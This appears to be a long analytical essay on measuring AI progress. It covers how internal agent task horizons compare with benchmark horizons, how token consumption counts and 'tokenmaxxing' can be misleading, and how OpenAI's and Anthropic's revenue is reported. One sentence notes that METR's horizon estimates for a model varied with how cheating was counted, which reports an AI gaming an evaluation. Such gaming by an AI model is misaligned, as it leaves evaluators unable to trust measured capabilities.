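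### Whether the two horizons are comparable

Naam acknowledges three objections to the comparison: that the ECI may not be the best starting point, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The third could matter most. METR's benchmark consists mainly of tasks that at least one person is known to have finished, but a researcher at work can't be sure that a task is possible. For example, the cause of a failed training run may have left no trace in the logs, in which case neither a person nor an agent will find it.

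The effect on an 80% horizon is surprisingly large. Take the model used earlier to explain METR's method, with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 24. Now let some share of the tasks be impossible, whatever their length:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 15% | 50 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 20% | 45 minutes | none |

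With 15% of tasks impossible, the model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it does only when the tasks are very short. With 20% impossible, it would have to succeed at all the rest. The model's ability is the same in every row. Correcting for this would require knowing how often people succeed at the same tasks.

OpenAI's results look somewhat like this. Its agents have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes but complete 46% of tasks roughly fifteen times as long. In the example without impossible tasks, the same increase in length cuts the success rate from 80% to under 10%. So length seems to explain only part of the agents' failures at OpenAI. Unclear instructions or missing background could produce the same pattern, and failures from those causes would reflect real weaknesses in the agents, or at least obstacles to using them.

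The choice of threshold also matters when the curve is this flat. A line drawn through OpenAI's two figures, on METR's usual scale, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. If success on the benchmark falls off as steeply as in the example, the gap at 50% would be a factor of about 8, compared with 33 at 80%. If the benchmark curve is flatter, the gap at 50% would be larger. This is a rough calculation from two points, which may not describe exactly the same agents, but it shows how much of the headline ratio could come from requiring 80% reliability. Some users need that level of reliability, but someone who can check an answer in a minute may accept far less.

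The task lengths may not be comparable either. METR times people as they do each task, but a company seldom pays someone to repeat work an agent has done, so it will usually have to rely on estimates. People tend to underestimate how long their work will take, and someone who knows the code needs less time than an engineer new to it. Both effects would make the internal horizons look shorter than METR's for work of the same difficulty.

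A horizon of around ten minutes also falls within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. If OpenAI's tasks have a similar stretch, a small change in reliability could move the horizon from 12 minutes to 25 or 5.

The benchmark side of the ratio is also uncertain, because it depends on converting one index to another. Even a direct measurement might not remove the uncertainty. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

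Naam's comparison leaves out Anthropic's models because, Naam writes, the company has not published data of the same detail and quality. The omission may matter, since Fable 5.2 did much better in Epoch's November test than an OpenAI model with a similar ECI score. But even if Anthropic's internal horizon were four times as long as OpenAI's, a gap of about 8 times would remain at 80% success.

Several of these problems exaggerate the gap, and together they could account for a good part of it, but probably not all of it. Epoch's graders had none of METR's reasons to prefer tidy tasks, and they also found that models with record benchmark scores could not do the work. Benchmark horizons probably overstate what agents can reliably do at these companies by a large factor, though perhaps one well below 33.

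### Does a lower level mean slower growth?

Naam also claims that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. A large gap between the two does not establish this. If benchmark horizons were always 33 times the internal ones, both would grow at the same rate, with real work about five doublings behind. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a delay of roughly a year and a half. A company that expected agents to manage a six-hour task now would have to wait until the spring of 2028.

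Naam therefore uses OpenAI's figures for June to October 2026 as evidence on growth. In that period, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the delay would get longer each month and the spring of 2028 would be too early.

However, four months is a short period, whereas METR's trend covers several years and many models. At the trend's latest pace, a horizon should slightly more than double between June and October, so the dispute is over whether OpenAI's horizon rose from, say, 5 or 6 minutes to 12 or started closer to 12. That is hard to measure because a horizon of this length can easily shift.

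The work may have changed as well. When agents improve, people trust them with harder problems, some of which take no longer than the old ones. The success rate at a given task length can then stay the same even as the agents get better. Staff also learn to write clearer instructions, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve. A company could separate these effects by saving a sample of June's tasks and giving them to October's agents. Without a test like this, the case for slower growth is much weaker than the case for a lower level.

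### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold a broader version of the view that benchmark results and performance at work are diverging. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a solution can be checked, and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of change in people and organisations to determine how soon its effects arrive.

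A plausible explanation is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the result. Epoch's October results are also consistent with this, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments or picking up a style from examples.

Hong and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence that performance at work lags behind benchmark performance and may rise abruptly. They expect more tasks to meet the standard as models improve, and people to then hand those tasks over, as Epoch has already begun to do with basic charts.

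Paid freelance work offers some evidence for the delay. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design, and human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, about double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Better software around the models may account for some of the increase. Even so, AI has become much better at this work, which is largely open-ended and judged by eye.

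Whether that refutes the idea of a growing chasm depends on the scale. If a coding benchmark rose from 60% to 90% while the automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, the gap would widen from 57.5 percentage points to 74.2. But the coding score would fall from 24 times the automation rate to less than 6 times, so the gap would shrink in relative terms. Measuring how many months later open-ended work reaches the same standard as comparable verifiable work would avoid this problem. Hong and colleagues are right if that delay stays constant, and Kapoor and colleagues are right if it keeps getting longer.

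Nobody has a long enough record to tell whether there is a chasm between benchmarks and open-ended work or only a delay. Fable's rise from 65% to 82% on Epoch's tasks and the freelance results both count against the simplest version of the chasm, in which AI hardly improves at open-ended work. GPT-6.2 Astra became stronger on benchmarks but stayed at 65% on Epoch's tasks, which counts against the idea that open-ended work automatically improves some time after benchmarks do.

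OpenAI's figures suggest that the division between verifiable and open-ended work is too simple. Agents failed at three quarters of the complex inference-code tasks, even though a computer can test whether such code runs correctly and how fast. They did well at checking training runs, which seems to depend more on judgment. Inference code may be harder for them because it has to fit into a large system with many requirements that no single test covers. If so, how much an agent needs to know about the surrounding system may matter as much as whether anyone can check its answer.

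### Private data and companies' own reports

Keeping the tasks private prevents contamination, but then outsiders can't look for impossible tasks, regrade doubtful answers or try another definition of success. They have to trust the company's account of what its staff asked for and whether they got it.

That trust is harder to give when the company is reporting on its own product. An AI company normally wants its agents to look capable, so OpenAI's admission that they fail at most complex inference work is more believable than a boast would have been. But OpenAI also has reasons to look cautious. *Research acceleration* discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and evidence that people remain central to research may reassure regulators who worry about it.

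Outside evaluators can help if companies let them publish their findings. According to Naam, METR recently examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models are accelerating AI progress, but Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

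## Token consumption

Epoch AI's test of models at work covered 11 tasks, whereas token counts cover nearly everything customers do with a company's models, whether or not it helps them. Providers already count tokens for billing, and a few publish totals. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption.

That is a claim about diffusion. Better models can push the count up as well, but some improvements push it down.

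### What providers count

Each AI company has its own rules for dividing text into tokens. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that a token is about four characters long. At that length, a 1,200-character message is about 300 tokens. A company whose tokens average three characters would count 400 for the same message.

There are also several kinds of token:

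- Input tokens are what the model reads, including the user's request and any documents, instructions and earlier conversation that go with it.
- Output tokens are what the model writes.
- Reasoning tokens are output that a reasoning model writes while it works towards an answer. Providers usually charge for them but often hide them from the user.
- Cached tokens are input that the model has read before. The provider stores the results of the first reading, so a second one takes much less computation and costs less.

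Cached tokens matter a great deal for coding agents. A language model keeps no memory from one step to the next, so the agent has to send it the whole history every time. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 50 steps, and the model writes 1,000 tokens at each step. With invented but plausible prices, the bill looks like this:

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
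| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 69,000 | $5.00 | $0.35 |
| Cached input | 2,156,000 | $0.50 | $1.08 |
| Output | 50,000 | $25.00 | $1.25 |
| Total | 2,275,000 | $1.17 on average | about $2.70 |

The job involved only 70,000 different tokens, but the model read most of them dozens of times. A provider could accurately report about 2.3 million tokens by counting everything, 119,000 by leaving out cached input, or 50,000 by counting only output.

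Token use also grows faster than the length of the job. Doubling the agent's job to 100 steps would triple its token use to about 7 million.

For these reasons, nobody can rank AI companies by their published totals. It is also unclear what Google's total includes. Pichai talks about tokens that Google's models "process", which suggests both input and output, but Benedict Evans, in *AI metrics*, describes the charts from Google and Microsoft as "tokens generated". Pichai doesn't mention cached tokens in his remarks.

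### Google's totals

A single company's figures are easier to compare over time, as long as it keeps counting tokens the same way. Google has published the longest notable series. The first, second and last figures below come from Pichai, and the other two come from The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

| Date | Tokens per month | Multiple of previous figure | Average growth per month |
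| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 49 | 38% |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | 2.0 | 104% |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 1.3 | 7% |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 2.5 | 14% |

If token consumption tracked AI progress, AI would have become twice as good in a single month of 2025 and then almost stopped improving for the rest of the summer, which would be very strange.

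The Decoder attributes most of the growth to Google moving its products to reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which go through many internal steps even to answer a message that just reads "Hi". An analysis it cites found that this model used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. At that ratio, moving one request in sixteen to the new model would double total token use even if the number of requests stayed the same. If the old model uses 1 unit of tokens per request, the average would rise to 15/16 + 17/16 = 2 units.

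The Decoder also suspects that video, images and audio contribute to the total, though Google doesn't publish a breakdown. It concludes that the total mainly reflects how much computing Google does.

Google also reports how many tokens its customers use through its API, the interface that lets other companies build Gemini models into their own software. This series is more recent and goes up to the autumn of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, compiled the quarterly figures, which work out over a 30-day month as follows:

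| Quarter | API tokens per minute | Equivalent per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | 0.30 quadrillion |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion | 0.43 quadrillion |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | 0.69 quadrillion |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | 0.95 quadrillion |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 1.38 quadrillion |

By October 2026, API customers alone were using slightly more tokens than all of Google's products had used a year earlier. API figures are a better guide to demand than the overall total, which Google can increase by adding an AI summary to a search page. API customers generally pay for what they use, and somebody either decided to send each request or wrote the software that sends it.

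### Users, requests and length

A token total is the product of three quantities:

tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

The equation is true by definition, so anyone who knows the total and two of the factors can calculate the third. Google's numbers appear to allow this. Between May 2025 and May 2026, its monthly token total rose 6.7-fold, from 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion, while monthly users of its chatbot, the Gemini app, rose 2.25-fold, from 400 million to 900 million. That leaves about a threefold rise for the other two factors combined.

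Pichai also said daily requests in the app had grown more than sevenfold. Each user was therefore making about three times as many requests as a year earlier, which accounts for the entire remaining increase. Tokens per request would have had to stay flat or fall slightly. But agents and video generation spread that year, and both use far more tokens per request than chat does.

This odd result probably arises because the calculation divides the tokens used across all Google's products by the users of only one, the Gemini app. In May 2026, the API handled about 19 billion tokens per minute, or 820 trillion a month, roughly a quarter of the total. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users, nearly three times as many as the app. Google's own programmers were using more than three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March.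 If the total includes these tokens, they make up a little under 3% of it.

API use seems to have grown at least as fast as Google's other token use. Google (2025) reported 7 billion API tokens per minute in October 2025, about 23% of that month's total. The share was 26% in May 2026. These figures suggest that direct API use was never close to half of the total, whereas Evans assumed in 2025 that most of Google's tokens came from businesses using the API. However, businesses also use Gemini through other Google products.

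It isn't clear what counts as a "user" in API traffic. One customer may run an app with a million users of its own, and another may run an agent that works all night unattended. Evans compares the general problem to SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Everyone who uses the internet relies on databases all day, but no one would ask how many times a day a person uses one. If AI models mostly end up inside other software, counting their users will make about as little sense.

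The average number of tokens per request is also misleading. If every request is a chat that takes 1,000 tokens, and one request in a thousand then becomes an agent run that takes a million, the average doubles even though the other 999 requests are unchanged. As with Evans's bandwidth figures, the total alone isn't enough to tell which factor is growing. Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the three factors separately for each product.

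### When better models use fewer tokens

A model that gets to the answer sooner, or fails less often, needs fewer tokens for the same work. The natural measure of this is tokens per completed task:

tokens per completed task = tokens per attempt / success rate

This assumes that the user retries failed attempts until one works, and that each attempt has the same chance of success. Here are two invented models:

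| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Tokens per completed task | 400,000 | 150,000 |

If customers switched to the new model and gave it the same work, token use would fall by more than 60%, and a chart of consumption would look like a collapse in demand. Customers would have to complete 2.7 times as many tasks to use as many tokens as before, which they might well do, since each task is now cheaper.

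Better models can also raise token use. The coding agent in the earlier example used 2.3 million tokens over 50 steps. A weaker one that got stuck and gave up after 10 steps would have used only about 255,000. Some of the recent growth in token use probably comes from models that can now keep going long enough to be worth running, but the totals look the same whether an agent spent an hour making progress or making none.

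Measuring tokens per completed task would distinguish these cases. But someone has to decide what counts as a task and check whether the model finished it, which brings back most of the problems with benchmarks. A lower number isn't always better, because a model that checks its own work uses more tokens and may make fewer mistakes. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so it makes more sense to compare their models by dollars per completed task.

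Another fix is to weight tokens by price, assuming that people pay more for tokens that are worth more to them. Suppose that in March a company uses 100 million tokens from a strong model at $5 per million and 100 million from a weak one at $0.50. By September it uses 80 million from the strong model at $4 and 400 million from the weak one at $0.25.

| Measure | March | September | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
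| Tokens | 200 million | 480 million | +140% |
| Tokens at March prices | $550 | $600 | +9% |
| Actual spending | $550 | $420 | −24% |

The middle row is probably the best summary of how much AI the company uses. Statisticians use the same method to calculate economic growth, holding prices constant so that a price cut doesn't look like a fall in output. The method works less well for AI because models change so quickly that a model released in June has no March price, and because free services such as AI Overviews have no price at all.

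Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a spending management platform used by American businesses. The average price these businesses paid for a million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. The same money therefore bought 69% more, and a company that cut its AI budget by 10% over those months could still have used 52% more tokens.

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes an informal version of price weighting at the e-commerce company Shopify. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, is more interested in who spends the most per token than in who has the biggest total bill. Developers with expensive tokens have turned out to be doing in-depth work.

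### Data from routing services and other outsiders

AI companies decide what to publish about their own token use, so independent counts are useful. One source is routing services, which let software developers use many companies' models through a single account and switch between them with a small code change. OpenRouter, a well-known example, publishes how many tokens its customers send to each model.

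These data have two advantages over company totals. The same observer counts tokens for every model, and the figures are published soon enough to show whether developers adopt a new model in the weeks after its release. Developers who switch have usually tried both models on their own work, so a lasting switch is evidence that the new model is better for them or cheaper.

OpenRouter's figures leave out most people who use AI, including those who type questions into ChatGPT or Gemini, programmers who subscribe to a coding tool, and big companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. People tend to choose a routing service to compare models and switch between them easily, so they are likely to switch sooner than other AI users and to care more about price. A free trial can also temporarily raise a model's ranking.

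Token share also favours wordy models. If two models each handle half the requests but one uses three times as many tokens per request, it will account for 75% of the tokens.

Ramp's data cover businesses on its platform that pay for AI, including those that buy directly from providers, but not consumers. The share of these businesses' usage that went to frontier models, the most advanced available, fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Khazarian, called the figures a "crack in the AI thesis" because cheaper tokens had not sharply increased demand for the best models. The figures could equally mean that mid-range models had become good enough for more of the work, which would be a kind of progress.

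Counting prompts instead of tokens keeps wordy models from inflating measured use. According to Rijo, the measurement company Comscore found that Gemini's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not disclose how many people it had sampled. The amount of work per prompt also varies, since one prompt may ask for a recipe and another may start an agent on a day's programming.

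### Tokenmaxxing

In the first half of 2026, several large technology companies began to treat token use as a sign of employee productivity. Staff responded by using as many tokens as they could, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. Reports from inside these companies suggest that token counts then became a worse guide to useful work, as Goodhart's law predicts.

The best-known case is Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Munis reports that employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user averaged 281 billion. That is about 108,000 tokens per second for the whole month, which is possible only with many agents running at once. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according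 to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*.

The leaderboard came down in April, two days after the news site The Information revealed it. Gergely says Meta abolished it after a public backlash, but Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down by choice.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely that the people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages. One long-serving engineer theorized that the waste might still benefit Meta, because more AI use creates more records of programmers working with AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model.

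Microsoft had had a similar leaderboard since January. A fairly new engineer there admitted to inflating their numbers for fear of looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked an AI questions that the documentation answered, which took ten times as long as reading it, and had the AI build prototypes of features that the engineer then threw away. At Salesforce, a widget showed employees the minimum they were expected to spend, and another tool let them look up what their colleagues spent. Many aimed for slightly above the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising no matter how much work there is.

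Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked token use on leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which cites the Financial Times. Some staff used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, to automate unnecessary work. Amazon had told employees that their token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) notes that several worried managers were looking at the counts anyway. Token counts can therefore become a target even when a company says they won't affect reviews.

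This evidence comes from interviews with a small number of employees, most of them anonymous, and people with a complaint are more likely to talk to a reporter. The interviews establish that padding happened at several companies, but nobody has measured what share of tokens it took up. Heavy use isn't always waste. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. This is an executive's impression, and Bosworth didn't describe any measurement to support it.

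Shopify built its token leaderboard in 2025, the first that Gergely knows of, and seems to have avoided most of the trouble. Thawar asks the biggest spenders what they are working on, so anyone padding their numbers would have to explain them. Shopify also cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps, which has caught runaway agents. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Token counts still seem useful there because someone checks what the tokens were used for.

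### The turn to spending caps

Enthusiasm for high token use faded once companies saw what it cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were all limiting employees' use of AI and that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. By then, the companies most keen on AI were spending $7,500 per employee per month. *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft had also introduced limits.

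Many companies had not planned for costs on this scale. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month (*A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades*, ABC News, 2026). Wang gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers who each use $200 of tokens a month, which adds up to $4 million a month that no manager had budgeted for. Wang also saw many people using one of Anthropic's most capable models to write emails. Some companies have therefore turned to software that sends easy requests to cheap models and keeps the expensive ones for hard problems.

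Uber's AI budget overrun became the standard example of overspending, but it is weak evidence of waste. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*, so it was spending at three times the planned rate. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents were about to become. The overrun shows that Uber's forecast was too low, and it would have been just as large if every token had been well spent.

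Uber's cap is also generous. Each employee can spend $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, and spending on one tool doesn't reduce the allowance for another, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). At the average price Ramp found in September, $1,500 buys about 2.2 billion tokens. That would stop someone like Meta's top user, who used more than a hundred times as much, but it leaves room for a lot of ordinary programming. Because the limit is in dollars, employees can use more tokens by choosing cheaper models.

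### How much of the demand was padding?

If tokenmaxxing had been common enough, published token totals for 2026 would be a poor measure of real demand. But Google was processing over 50 times as many tokens as Meta's 60 trillion a month. Counting methods differ, so the comparison is only rough.

The value of Meta's tokens is also hard to estimate. Gergely calculates that they would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. The total would be $300 million at the $5 per million that Munis uses to value the top user's tokens, and $69 million at the $1.15 per million that Ramp's customers paid on average in March. Cached tokens could account for much of the difference, because agents use them in huge numbers and they cost very little. Gergely guesses that Meta paid more than $100 million after discounts.

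A better approach is to look at Meta's share of a provider's business. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Meta accounts for 3–5% of Anthropic's business, even though Meta was using 70 trillion tokens a month in February. If all those tokens had been useless, Anthropic's sales would have been inflated by about 5% at most. If five other companies were each as big a customer as Meta, and a third of the tokens at all six were padding, the inflation would be 6–10%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that big technology companies were probably not a disproportionate source of AI companies' revenue.

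Spending cuts later in the year offer a rough check. Ramp found that the top 1% of spenders, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, or about 8% of business revenue. Some of that drop must have come from switching to cheaper models rather than reducing padding, and companies may have made further cuts afterwards. Still, both calculations suggest that padding was a modest part of total demand, perhaps a tenth or less.

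Big Technology's *The Token Reckoning is Here and It’s Not What You Think* reports that only 18% of tokens go to things that ship. Even if that is right, the other 82% are not necessarily waste. Programmers have always thrown away drafts, run tests and looked into ideas that came to nothing, and much useful work, such as answering a question about old code, never ships.

Padding of 10% is small next to the growth in Google's API traffic, which more than quadrupled in a year, but it can matter a lot when growth is measured over a few months. Suppose real use rises by a steady 20% a quarter, from 100 to 120 to 144, and padding adds 10% in the middle quarter only. The published figures will be 100, 132 and 144, so growth will seem to drop from 32% to 9% even though real use grew by 20% both times.

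Google's figures fit this pattern slightly at first. API tokens per minute rose by up to 60% in the first quarter of 2026, when leaderboards were popular, and by about 38% in the second. But they rose by another 40% in the third quarter, after many companies had introduced caps, which should not have happened if padding had caused most of the growth. Google may be unusual, though, because most of the stories about tokenmaxxing involve Anthropic's models and tools built on them. In May, Pichai was telling companies that they could save money by moving work to Google's cheaper Gemini Flash models, so the caps may have led customers to switch to Google.

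### Intensity of use and demand for computing

Token counts show how intensively people use AI much better than they show how much people benefit from it. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that by July 2026, nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous year. In May the number had been just over 375. A survey of whether companies use AI would have counted all of these customers as users in both months and missed the increase.

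Token counts are most useful inside a company early on, when managers need to know whether staff have started using AI tools. LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026) calls token use a good proxy for adoption but a terrible one for productivity. Angie Jones, who ran AI tools for engineers at the payments company Block, tracked tokens early on and stopped once it was clear that people had adopted AI.

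Token counts are also a reasonable guide to demand for computing, since a provider has to run its chips for every token, but they need some adjustment. A large model does more computation per token than a small one, and cached tokens need very little. Providers also keep cutting costs. Google said in July that it had cut the cost of a response in AI Mode, its conversational search, to the lowest since launch. Token counts will therefore usually grow faster than the computing needed to produce them.

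Token counts can also understate demand. Pichai said in July that Google was "supply constrained", meaning that customers wanted more than its data centres could deliver. In that case, the token total measures what Google could supply. Some of the rise from 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter to nearly 32 billion in the third may therefore reflect new capacity serving customers who were already waiting.

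## Company revenue

Revenue counts only what customers pay for, weighted by price, whereas a token total counts a token that an employee wasted the same as one that saved an hour's work. A business that spends $1,000 a month on an AI model has decided that the model is the best use of that money.

Revenue is harder to fake than a benchmark score. A developer can raise a score by training its model on similar problems, but to raise revenue it has to get outsiders to pay. Revenue also covers work that nobody knows how to test. For example, a law firm that pays for help with contracts judges the results by its own standards, and revenue reflects that judgment along with those of other customers. Revenue is also measured in dollars, which are a natural unit, unlike benchmark points.

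### How fast revenue has grown

The most useful series adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. It comes from You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*:

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth since previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

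The last figure is extrapolated to a full year from a 3.5-fold increase in under eight months. Technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by even 100% a year. By August, Anthropic was reportedly at $65 billion and OpenAI at over $40 billion. Growth may have slowed a little during the year. The companies' combined figure nearly doubled in the first three months, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again, though You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take these rates literally.

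Anthropic released better figures in the autumn, when it filed an S-1, the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company took in $17 billion from July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, but 47% a quarter still compounds to about 4.7-fold a year, the same rate at which the two companies together grew in 2025.

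OpenAI's revenue growth seems to have stopped, at least for now. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

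### Run rate and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company records for a period that has ended. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), but its run rate at the end of that year was $9 billion. Both figures are correct, but booked revenue adds up all twelve months, and revenue in most of them was much lower than in the last. Comparing one fast-growing company's run rate with another's annual revenue can therefore cause an error of a factor of two by itself.

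When growth stops, run rate stays flat but quarterly revenue can still rise, so a journalist could accurately describe the same quarter as stagnation or as healthy growth. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI took in about $10 billion. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, it will book $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third.

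Run rates also depend on how a company calculates them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. A customer that spends $10 million on a one-off project during those four weeks adds $130 million to the run rate. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its current figure. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither company's reporting would pass an audit by a big accounting firm.

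Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to check. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives an annual rate to set beside the run rates that the press reported around the same time:

| Quarter | Booked revenue | Times four | Reported run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $5 billion (around the end of July) |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.0 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion (end of December) |
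| Q1 2026 | about $4.7 billion | $19 billion | over $27 billion (end of March) |
| Q3 2026 | $17 billion | $68 billion | $65 billion (end of July) |

The revenue figures for Q4 2025 and Q1 2026 are the published totals minus the other quarters' revenue. The July 2025 run rate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025).

A quarter's revenue reflects the average rate over the quarter, which is roughly the rate at its midpoint. The December and March run rates should therefore be higher than the quarterly averages, and they are. The July 2026 run rate should be a little lower. A company at $65 billion at the end of July, growing by 47% a quarter, would reach about $69 billion by the middle of August, and the filing implies $68 billion. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, warned that leaked revenue figures hardly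 ever match what companies report once they go public. Anthropic's matched well, but OpenAI is still private, so its figures have not been checked in the same way.

### Sales through cloud platforms

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps a share of the payment. The developer can report the whole sale as revenue and the provider's share as a cost (gross reporting), or report only its own share as revenue (net reporting).

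Suppose a customer buys $100 of tokens through a cloud platform and the developer's part is $20:

| | Gross | Net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Cloud provider's part, booked as a cost | $80 | none |
| Left for the developer | $20 | $20 |

If a developer keeps 20% of a sale made through another company's cloud, as in the table, gross reporting shows five times as much revenue as net reporting, though the developer keeps the same amount. Anthropic reports such sales gross. OpenAI reports its sales through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, net, and The Decoder puts its share at 20%. Under the accounting rules, the method depends on which company is the principal, meaning the one responsible to the customer for the product, and which is an agent. Anthropic considers itself the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal on Azure. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor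 interviewed for Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says companies with the same business model can reasonably reach different answers.

In the spring, the choice between gross and net reporting was enough to change which company was ahead. Albergotti reported in April that gross reporting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, and judged that Anthropic hadn't quite overtaken it. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, made the same complaint in a memo to staff. By September the choice no longer affected the ranking. Net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure by about 6–10%, according to an Axios source, and still leave it about $19–21 billion ahead.

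The combined $105 billion mixes net and gross revenue. Counting both companies' revenue as net would lower the total by roughly $4 billion to $6.5 billion, while counting both as gross would raise it by $8 billion, or more if OpenAI's cloud sales have grown since April. Both adjustments are far too small to explain the rise from $30 billion.

The accounting method affects revenue growth only when the mix of sales changes. If a developer that reports net has $100 of direct sales and half of its customers move to a cloud platform on the terms above, its revenue drops to $60 even though customers spend as much as before. OpenAI has been expanding its partnership with Amazon's cloud, so a shift like this could partly explain why its revenue was flat in autumn, if it also books those sales net. The shift would not distort profit in the same way, because the cost disappears along with the revenue.

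### Price and quantity

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so a price cut can hide growth in use. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens at $10 per million and pay $1,000. The price halves and they buy half as many again:

revenue = $5 × 150 = $750

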